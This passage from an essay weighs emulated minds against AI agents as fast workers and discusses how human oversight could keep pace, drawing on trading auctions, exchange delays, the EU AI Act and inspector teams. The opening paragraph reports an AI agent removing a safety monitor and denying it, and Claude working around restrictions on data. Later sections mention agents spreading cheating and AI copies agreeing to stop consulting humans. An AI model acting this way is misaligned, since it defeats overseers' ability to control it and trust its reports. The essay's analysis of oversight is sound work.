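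Training is also imperfect. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic trains Claude to have, also says that Claude may fall short of them. The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) include Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and working around restrictions on data. Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

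An emulation could resist such training in ways an agent might not. It would remember a life before the job, and could recognize and resent an attempt to make it obedient. Developers could edit its brain, but that would weaken the reason for trusting it as a copy. But an emulation could also understand why the residents deserve a hearing, and keep giving them one after its owner lost interest. Agents are easier to shape, which also makes it easier for a less careful developer to undo their training, at least with models that anyone can download and retrain.

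### Could the reviewer be fast too?

If waiting for people is the problem, perhaps something faster could review the work. Automated checks already do this and can catch more dangerous commands than people do, but they can't consent on anyone's behalf.

An emulated reviewer, being both human-derived and fast, could read a plan with human understanding and keep pace with the agents it supervised. At a speedup of 5, it would need 3 minutes for a judgement that takes a person 15.

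By the 2026 memo's cost estimates, an emulated reviewer would rarely be worth the money for an AI agent. Fifteen minutes of the emulation's work would cost about $2,000, compared with $50 for a human professional on call, so the customer would pay nearly $10,000 for each hour saved. An emulated worker has more reason to use an emulated reviewer, because 12 minutes of its own idle computing would cost about $8,000. Emulations would therefore probably be the first to use emulated review, which would also make biological humans less necessary to them.

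If costs fell far enough, a fresh emulation of each resident might answer on that resident's behalf. Its answer would be a better prediction than a language model's guess, but the resident still wouldn't have decided anything. The emulation might also have interests of its own, especially if it wouldn't have to live near the power line. A market in reviewers would bring back the pressure for speed, since owners could hire whichever emulations approved fastest.

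### Taking away the prize for being first

Rules for the competition may be more dependable than any choice of which kind of mind to use. Financial markets are the best-studied example, because traders have competed for years at speeds no person can follow.

A futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York track the same 500 large American companies, and over a minute their prices move together almost perfectly. But Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, showed that this correlation disappears at very short intervals. When the price in Chicago jumps, the New York price is briefly out of date, and the fastest trader can buy or sell at the old price for a nearly certain profit.

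Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that these gaps typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 but only seven thousandths in 2011. The profit from a typical gap hardly changed despite the competition, but traders had to be faster to get it. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, reports that their spending included $300 million on a private cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round trip for a message from about 16 thousandths of a second to 13.

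Much of the cost falls on ordinary investors. A firm that offers to buy and sell shares often can't withdraw its old prices before faster rivals take advantage of them. To cover the losses, it charges everyone slightly more. Each trader has good reason to buy speed, even though they could all save money by agreeing not to.

Budish and colleagues blamed the rule that exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. They proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval and then trade them at a single price. They suggested an interval of one second in the 2013 draft and a tenth of a second in the published paper. Under the old rule, a lead of three thousandths of a second wins every race. With auctions every tenth of a second, that lead matters only if news breaks in the last three thousandths of a second before an auction, which is 3% of the time. Otherwise, the traders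 have all seen the news by the time of the auction and have to compete by offering a better price.

In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that continuous markets rest on the implicit assumption that computers are infinitely fast, and that auctions would also make small sudden crashes less likely.

Most exchanges have kept continuous trading. Taiwan's stock exchange used to run an auction every few seconds, but switched to continuous trading in 2020. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. During the delay, IEX can update the prices of certain waiting orders, so a fast trader can't trade against them at an old price. IEX became a full stock exchange in 2016 and has kept its delay, so such a rule can work in a real market. But IEX handles only a few percent of American share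 trading, and traders who want speed can go elsewhere. NYSE American copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it about two years later.

Exemptions from a delay can also change who benefits from it. In 2015, Toronto's Alpha exchange began delaying most orders by one to three thousandths of a second, but let some firms post and withdraw offers without the delay. Those firms could see prices move elsewhere and pull their offers before a delayed order arrived.

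An auction held at fixed intervals works the same way whatever the traders' values or origin. The exchange only has to check which orders arrived before the deadline, and an emulation, an AI agent and a person trading by telephone would all get the same price. A customer could apply a similar rule to the 40-hour task with four two-hour consultations by accepting results only at fixed times, with the work starting just after one of them.

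| Speedup k | Gain from skipping, results accepted at any time | Accepted once an hour | Accepted once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 times | 3 times | None |
| 100 | 21 times | 9 times | None |
| 1,000 | 201 times | 9 times | None |

With a daily deadline, a mind that asks its four questions delivers in the same round as one that doesn't. The interval between deadlines has to be longer than people take to answer. An interval of a tenth of a second would reduce racing between machines, but it wouldn't give any human time to review a trade.

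Daily deadlines would remove only the advantage of finishing first. A mind that skips its questions could still do more jobs in a day, unless the customer also limited the number of jobs. Exchanges also have the advantage that every order must pass through them, which isn't true of many industries. A government could set a common closing date for bids to build a power line. Nobody has the same control over when a new app is released, though the large app stores come close.

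### What does the law require?

A deadline makes consultation feasible, but a supplier who sees no point in it still won't do it. The law can require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

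This mostly gives people the right to intervene, and seldom requires them to approve each action first. The main exception is identifying people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act exempts some uses in areas such as policing and border control. Elsewhere, a company could often comply by giving a trained person a working stop button. That would achieve little if an agent finished the job in 24 minutes while its supervisor was away, although a regulator might decide that such oversight wasn't effective.

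None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. Ordinary programming agents mostly fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

The Act wasn't written with emulations in mind, but an emulation might well fit its definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy. Human oversight has to come from "natural persons", a legal term for human beings, so an emulated reviewer presumably wouldn't count. If courts later recognized emulations as persons, emulations might escape the oversight duty and also qualify to oversee the AI agents that remained under it. Owners would then have a reason to move work to whichever kind of mind the rule didn't slow down, as with the exempt firms in Toronto.

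### Could copies keep one another to a rule?

A rule is only useful if competitors keep it, and Shulman thought emulations might be unusually good at this. Two rival countries could each supply copies of a trusted emulation to a joint inspection team. All members would see the same information, and each would have its own way of alerting the outside world to a violation. Messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. Restarting the inspectors regularly would stop them from taking secrets back to their countries. With enough copies, there could be an inspector for each of the other residents.

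Such a team could check that emulations really consulted biological humans before acting. Its strength would come from its members' different lineages. If an inspector has a 50% chance of missing a violation, five different inspectors who err independently would all miss it about 3% of the time. Being identical helps copies trust one another, but five identical inspectors might all make the same mistake, and the chance that they all miss the violation could stay close to 50%.

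AI agents could do this kind of inspection sooner and more cheaply, and restarting them raises fewer moral objections. They may also need inspection less, since a few vendors could agree on a default setting for most agents. However, agents that share a model don't necessarily share a purpose, because they work for different owners. Vaid's teams of identical agents also spread cheating very effectively. Copies of one conscientious person would have a better reason to care about the rule itself, and might notice when someone followed its wording but defeated its purpose. On balance, agents seem more likely to benefit from Shulman's idea in practice, mainly because the inspectors would be affordable. Emulations would benefit more if they were cheap and the original person was well chosen.

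Shulman acknowledged that the same coordination could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state. Copies that trust one another completely could also agree to stop consulting everyone else. At least one inspector's alarm would therefore have to reach biological humans in time for them to act on it. With a daily deadline, humans warned in the morning could block the work before it took effect that night.
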